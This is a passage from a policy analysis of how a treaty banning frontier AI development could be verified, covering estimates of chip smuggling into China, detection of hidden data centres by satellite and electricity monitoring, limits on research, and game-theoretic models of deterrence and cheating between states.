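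Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. That might change if much simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

The closest real test so far is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

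Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely partly on the same news reports. The researchers also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

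Other estimates are similarly uncertain. Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. They warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

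The publicly alleged cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and sent many of them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also accuse the men of trying to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and government inspectors, though surveillance cameras recorded some of their preparations.

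In the other large case, Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors connected the two cases on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a new defendant, Sam Shao, for conspiring with Liaw and others to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate in April, so its total may count some chips twice.

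Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the alleged smuggling, and they have yet to prove their case against the defendants. Huang testified to the Senate that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because the chips probably leak from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). If so, a seller that checks only its own buyers will miss most of the diversion.

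Such checks do sometimes work. In another case that March, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

Public records reveal much less than police investigations do. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together these were worth less than 1% as much as the servers in the Super Micro case. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of smuggling.

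Companies also export chipmaking technology illegally. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous twelve months for illegally sending semiconductor technology to China. The largest was a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of manufacturing equipment. These exports may matter more in the long run than chip smuggling, because a country that can make its own chips does not need to smuggle them.

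Smugglers would probably get fewer chips past a treaty than past these export controls. Selling the restricted chips is legal within China, so American officials are trying to suppress a trade that the Chinese authorities have little reason to stop. If China signed a ban, its police would look for the same smugglers, and inspectors would track chips from the factory instead of trusting a buyer's paperwork. But chips already smuggled into China would be a problem from the start, because the United States does not know where most of them are and would depend on China to declare them.

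### Chips that are already hidden

A search for existing chips would start with records of who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

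A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. The sites Epoch AI has located hold just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres and used only public sources. Inspectors with access to company accounts should be able to locate a much larger share.

A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed treaty, but acknowledges that nobody knows. Even the top of that range is about 2% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, which implies that inspectors would find nearly everything. The top of the range is also below Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers have taken to China. Both figures could be right only if China declared a good part of its smuggled chips. The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, but there are no good estimates of how quickly.

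Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment, without anyone's permission. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. A building for them could cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it would have large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

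Smaller sites look much more ordinary, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

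The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A data centre that a government was trying to hide would also be harder to find than the ordinary ones in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

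The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but the sites that satellites reliably find are more than 600 times larger. This gap would matter more as developers learned to build dangerous systems with less compute. If they needed only a tenth as much, inspectors at monitored data centres and chip factories would still be watching the same chips. But anyone looking for a hidden project would have to find a site a tenth of the size, among many more buildings that resemble it.

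### What electricity meters could reveal

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute is more hopeful about finding small sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling, which is as much as 20 average American homes use. A cluster of this size would therefore stand out clearly on a household meter.

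Inspectors can learn more from when a business uses power than from how much it uses. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses use far less power at night, whereas a training run draws power around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an almost constant load. If the same proportion held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check.

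Electricity companies already do something similar. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip cluster needs. Parshall estimated that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites. Each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The province's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

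A site whose operators carefully disguised its power use would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit likely places in person. Parshall estimates how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. In many of the scenarios, they would need around 30,000 a year, about as many inspections as the American workplace-safety agency carries out. That would be expensive but conceivable. The analysis covers only power from the public grid.

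Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because they see a site of 100 H100-equivalents as one medium-sized electricity customer among millions. Parshall's daily patterns would narrow the search a great deal, but only if inspectors could get accurate data from the electricity companies. This is realistic when a government wants to catch a company or a criminal group on its own territory. A government running its own secret project could withhold or falsify the data. Other countries would then have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors, which are much less likely to reveal a small site.

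### Research that needs few chips

The MIRI draft's limits on research would be harder to check than its limits on chips, because research leaves little physical trace.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, used the original papers to estimate how much computing power each had required. About half required no more capacity than eight H100 chips, and about two-thirds required less than 16. The transformer, the 2017 design on which most modern language models are built, was developed on eight older chips with less than a tenth of the combined capacity of one H100. A treaty that left clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored would therefore have missed most of this work.

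These figures probably understate what a secret laboratory would need. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he left out failed ones and much of the later testing of ideas on large models, where many that succeeded in small experiments fail. The hardware needed for the innovations in his sample also more than doubled each year, and if that continued, a typical one in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would learn to use them more efficiently. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

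Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, has since looked for ways to enforce its research restrictions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures in four groups:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
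| Checking declared chips | 5 | Looking for new methods in training runs, monitoring what people ask models to do |
| Limiting the spread of capabilities | 3 | Securing secret algorithms and models that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing covert projects. He suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But defectors took many years to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a secret AI laboratory could be far smaller.

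Scher prefers automated checks for companies that stopped frontier research but kept selling existing models. An AI system could read a company's code and alert inspectors only if it found signs of forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody could fool it. Auditors could also work inside the company full time. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

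Another of his proposals would make secret discoveries harder to use. Inspectors would examine the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A covert group might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it used the algorithm in a large monitored data centre. It could still use the algorithm on its hidden chips.

Some precedents are less reassuring than they sound. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has used this power, even though Syria and Russia broke the treaty. Scher also warns that governments with powers to monitor researchers could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

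For now, the researchers who matter to frontier AI are few enough to watch. Scher puts their number at thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that making their work illegal would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, since most people and investors obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative. The estimate also assumes that the law applies to everyone, whereas a government running a secret project would protect its own researchers from prosecution and could order them to take part.

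Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI that can do research would make it worse. Today a covert project needs both skilled people and chips, so investigators can look for either. Once AI can do most of the research, a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would then have far fewer people who might talk, and its computers could both propose new ideas and test them. Scher says he is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. A ban adopted soon would be easier to check than one adopted after AI takes over most of the research, a shift that has already begun at the leading companies.

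## How far could a secret project get?

How dangerous a hidden stock of chips is depends on what its owner could train with it. If a secret project got 40% of an H100's peak speed, a little less than a well-run company manages, each chip would perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run would then last, in seconds,

training compute / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. Ten thousand H100s would take about three days to perform 10^24 FLOP and 290 days to perform 10^26. A hundred thousand, the top of the range Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out for a hidden site, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

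Comparing these amounts with estimates for known models gives an idea of what they could produce. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI, which labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

| Training run | FLOP | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 | On 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 years | 3 months | 10 days |
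| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 12 years | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

A project with 10,000 hidden chips could therefore repeat the training of a good model from early 2025 within months. It probably could not do the same for the best models of late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs now take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and even 100,000 H100s would need four years to complete one. This is only an extrapolation, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

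The table also leaves out the work that comes before a big training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that the leading companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find a good training recipe. The times in the table are about right for a project that copies a known recipe, but too short for one that has to invent its own.

Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 at separate sites and combine them for a single training run. Twenty such clusters would make 100,000 chips, though each extra site would increase the risk of discovery.

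### Why the same chips go further each year

All these times shrink as methods improve. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, whether the reduction comes from better algorithms or better data. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold (3^4) in four years.

The older, threefold estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

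Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on how it averages them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

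It matters enormously for a ban which of these is right. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today:

| Saving each year | Compute needed in four years | On 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 31 years | 6 months |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 years | 5 weeks |
| Tenfold | 10^22 | 18 days | 7 hours |

If the compute needed for a given task fell tenfold a year, a task that now needs a large hidden data centre would fit on an unmonitored cluster within four years. A treaty authority could respond by lowering its compute thresholds, but that helps only where inspectors are already watching. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

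The data behind the high estimates are thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold in a month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

The high estimates also mainly describe catching up, which is easier than moving ahead. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. A secret project could copy today's models this way with little compute, but it couldn't reach superintelligence this way because there would be none to distil.

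Some of the savings may also depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains up to 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements are like this, a project with a fixed number of chips will benefit less from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute keeps growing.

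That would help a ban work, but the evidence is weak. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to runs 100,000 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that AI researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing. People limited to small clusters would look for methods that work on them.

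### How much would a research ban slow this down?

Scher's speculative guess was that outlawing frontier research would leave 1–10% of the present effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that can turn effort into a rate of progress:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is the labour of researchers, human or AI, and E is the compute they have for research. If a ban cut both to a tenth, progress would slow to a tenth of its present rate, and four years' worth would take 40. If it cut only the labour, progress would continue at 28% of the present rate, and four years' worth would take 14. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a similar assumption about compute, namely that a lab needs four times as much for research to go twice as fast.

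Even a successful research ban would probably not stop the decline in the compute required. If the decline slowed to a tenth of its present rate, the requirement would still fall ninefold in 20 years on the older estimate and a hundredfold on Epoch AI's. After a hundredfold fall, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need 100, and a ban might well have to last those 20 years.

The formula probably overestimates the progress of secret research, because it counts all the remaining researchers as one team. Groups hiding from the police could not share results, and several of them might waste years on the same dead end. But a government running its own project could keep far more than a tenth of its best people at work.

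The limit on compute for experiments may matter more than the limit on people. Barnett found that most of the innovations he studied needed little hardware, but a survey by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer partly supports both findings. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but its full value appeared only in much larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that saves half the compute at 10^15 FLOP and 99.9% at 10^25. A secret team could discover such a method on a small cluster without learning how much compute it would save at larger scales.

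### Working alone

Secrecy would also cut a project off from other people's ideas. The two open models in Barnett's study drew on 36 innovations, many of them published by other groups, and under a ban nobody would publish new ones. The project also could not advertise for staff, and most of the people it wanted would have legal jobs to choose from.

Money would be a serious problem for a company but not for a large state. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a company can spend that much only if it has customers or investors. A secret project would have neither, at least not openly. But at 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $300 million and 100,000 about $3 billion, which many governments could pay from their defence budgets.

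The chips would wear out, and the project would have to get replacements past the inspectors at the factories. If a tenth failed each year, a stock of 10,000 would shrink to about 6,600 in four years and 3,500 in ten. If a research ban slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of the older estimate, better methods would roughly offset these losses. The project would also lack newer hardware, whose performance per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year.

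However, a ban would stop the leading developers, so even a slow secret project could catch up and pass them. Without a ban, a group with 10,000 H100s would fall further behind every month. It would need four years to match Grok 4's training run, and by then the largest runs would have grown 625-fold if the recent trend continued.

A secret project could also start from an existing model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep them after a ban begins. The best of these open-weight models in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A project that began with such a model would skip the most expensive part of the work and go straight to post-training. Ten thousand hidden H100s would pass the MIRI draft's post-training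 limit of 10^23 FLOP in seven hours, and even 16 would reach it in six months.

A state with 10,000 or more hidden chips could therefore probably get close to the present frontier, and perhaps somewhat beyond it. It is much harder to judge whether it could build superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute that would take. A company or criminal group would have a far worse chance, mostly because it would lack the money and staff.

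### When AI does the research

These handicaps would matter less if AI could replace the missing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how close that is. METR staff examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. AI R&D there was moving at roughly twice its earlier pace, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI.

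The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it.

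If the overall pace of progress doubles, researchers' productivity must have risen by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates this rise in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. She calls it very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

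If AI made researchers ten times as productive, it would undo much of what a research ban achieves. Suppose again that a ban leaves a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the compute for research. The tenfold boost would bring effective labour back to its old level, and progress would run at 35% of the old rate instead of 10%. Four years' worth of progress would then take 11 years instead of 40.

A hidden project would probably gain less than that, because it would have to divide its small stock of chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. Tadepalli argues that compute for research also explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas, and when he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR confidently ruled out faster growth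 in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli is referring to compute used for experiments. If he is right, limits on chips would restrain even a project with excellent AI researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes another possible limit, the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining their results.

Automation would help a secret project most by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. Suppose each member of staff has a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within the year is then about 99% with 500 people, 40% with 50, and 10% with ten. In reality the chances are not independent, because a government can frighten or indoctrinate a whole workforce at once, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed secret for years with tens of thousands of workers. But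 even a government that could keep that many people quiet would find it much easier with ten.

Any control that relies on watching researchers would weaken in the same way. Inspectors could interview every known expert and still miss a project in which a few unknown engineers supervised AI systems that did the work. They would have to watch the AI systems instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. Resident auditors could check these at a company that had declared its work, but not at a hidden site running a copy of an open-weight model. Once a developer has published the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, no later treaty could recall every copy.

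## What inspection and punishment would make cheating not worth it?

A ban can hold even if inspectors would miss many secret projects. A government tempted to cheat has to weigh the gains from escaping detection long enough against the losses if it is caught, so a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how large that chance must be and whether the parties would pay for it, using the example of a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The same calculation applies to a ban, which has to hold for longer.

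### How often inspectors have to succeed

Gan gives each country four possible payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond (T) | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race openly (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race if nobody were watching. The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and control of the technology is worth 4, with control shared equally unless one country breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the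 results show how the parts of the model interact, not what a real treaty would need.

Suppose that monitoring would expose a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of no finding in w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−mw). Here w is the response window, the time others have to find a violation and act on it. If they find it in time, they restart their own programme and the cheat ends up in an open race. On average, cheating is therefore worth

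e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Keeping the pause is worth C. Both sides pay for the monitoring either way, so its cost doesn't affect this choice. Cheating doesn't pay if its average value is no more than C, which means that

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Dividing by T − R and taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so w is 12 at the start. The logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383. Dividing that by 12 gives the rate needed for deterrence, 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

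Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will join unless C − 27m is at least R. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Deterrence requires fewer, so an agreement is possible.

However, monitoring at the minimum rate would expose only 32% of cheats in time, so the other 68% would succeed. Gan's governments don't attempt a breakout because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out at 2.5, the same as they get by complying. But a ruler who overestimated the prize or the project's secrecy would attempt one, and would probably succeed.

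A treaty meant to stop such a ruler has to aim for a lower chance that a breakout succeeds. Keeping that chance at or below β requires a monitoring rate of at least ln(1/β)/w.

| Chance that a breakout would succeed | Findings needed a month | Cost to each country | Value of cooperating after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 3.6 | −1.1 |
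| 5% | 0.250 | 6.7 | −4.2 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the parties would refuse anything below the second row. Even if they spent everything they gained from cooperating, an attempted breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 5% would cost more than four times what they gain, so they would agree to it only if monitoring became about four and a half times cheaper. Gan's cost covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason states refuse inspections.

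### Why the response window shrinks

Chip factories keep working during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research goes twice as fast after a year. The follower is no closer to the leader than before, but if it starts a secret programme late in the pause, it has more chips to use and catches up faster.

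| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperating after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The window becomes shorter than this at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after then, but monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

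The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could not start. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if either the leader's programme restarted after a two-month delay or compute doubled every three months. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040.

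Rivals have less time to begin an agreement when they are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost no agreement could begin. The follower in Gan's standard case is much weaker. Its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and most of its early progress comes from copying the leader. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the real time available for beginning an agreement may be shorter than in Gan's standard case.

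However, Gan counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and stayed frozen for the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. This is less reassuring under a ban, because the leader has no restart date.

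The parties could also delay the point at which cheating becomes worthwhile. Gan calculates that if the treaty committed both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors checked this too, cooperation would be worth more and would last until month 25.5. Stopping the growth of compute would help more directly, since that growth shortens the catch-up time in the model. The MIRI draft lets monitored factories keep making chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes a breakout too quick, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the treaty dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. They chose the milder rule so that people could keep using today's AI. Gan's results suggest that this choice becomes riskier the longer the ban lasts. Algorithmic progress would add to the risk because it also reduces the compute a cheat needs.

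### How late a discovery can come

In Gan's model, if cheating is discovered in time, the two countries return to where they would have been in an open race. But a cheat might keep the lead it built in secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two firms but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from zero to a top speed of one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below one. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay L, so a firm that secretly switches to top speed builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances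 at half the top speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at top speed. The rival then races too, but never catches up.

Whether pacing survives depends on the delay and on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. For an illustration, suppose that g is one half and that firms discount future profits by 10% a year. A year's full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 36%. If the danger is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these limits:

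| Risk of disaster per year | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5% | Pacing always fails |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

When the danger is moderate, deterring cheating depends on discovering it early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies, where they would see new models before release. That would help with companies that let them in, but a government could hide a military project for much longer, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons.

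In the last row of the table, the danger is great enough that a firm whose rival is pacing would lose by racing even if the rival never responded. This is better than deterrence because no threat is needed. The firms still need some trust, because both firms racing is also a stable outcome in this version of the model, however long the delay.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

The punishment for cheating is to restart the race, which also endangers the world. Gan's leader will do it only if racing (R) is better than waiting (S). In the baseline, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the leader would race. But if the chance of catastrophe when both race were 60% instead of 40%, racing would be worth 0.4 and the leader would rather wait. No amount of monitoring would then deter the cheat, because it could carry on even after inspectors had exposed it.

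As a country's fear of catastrophe grows, the temptation to cheat and the threat change at different points. The table changes only how much a country values survival, holding the value of controlling the technology at 4 and keeping Gan's other numbers.

| Value of survival | Breakout (T) | Cooperation (C) | Race (R) | Waiting (S) | Does cheating tempt it? | Would it race to punish a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
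| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | No | No |

Two countries in the bottom row can trust each other without any threat, but two in the middle row cannot, because each would like to cheat and neither would respond to the other's cheating by racing. With these numbers, this problem arises when survival is worth between 3 and 8. A country in the bottom row is even worse off when it faces one in the top row, because its rival fears AI less and can cheat knowing that it will not race in response.

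Gan reports a similar result for a more dangerous scenario, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to race isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made racing safe enough. By month 10.4, however, the shrinking window has ended cooperation.

Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to choose between letting a suspected secret project continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. For anyone who accepts their view of the danger, the second option is hardly a punishment, because it risks the extinction the ban is meant to prevent. Such a ban needs a penalty that doesn't involve building superintelligence.

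### Sanctions and forfeits

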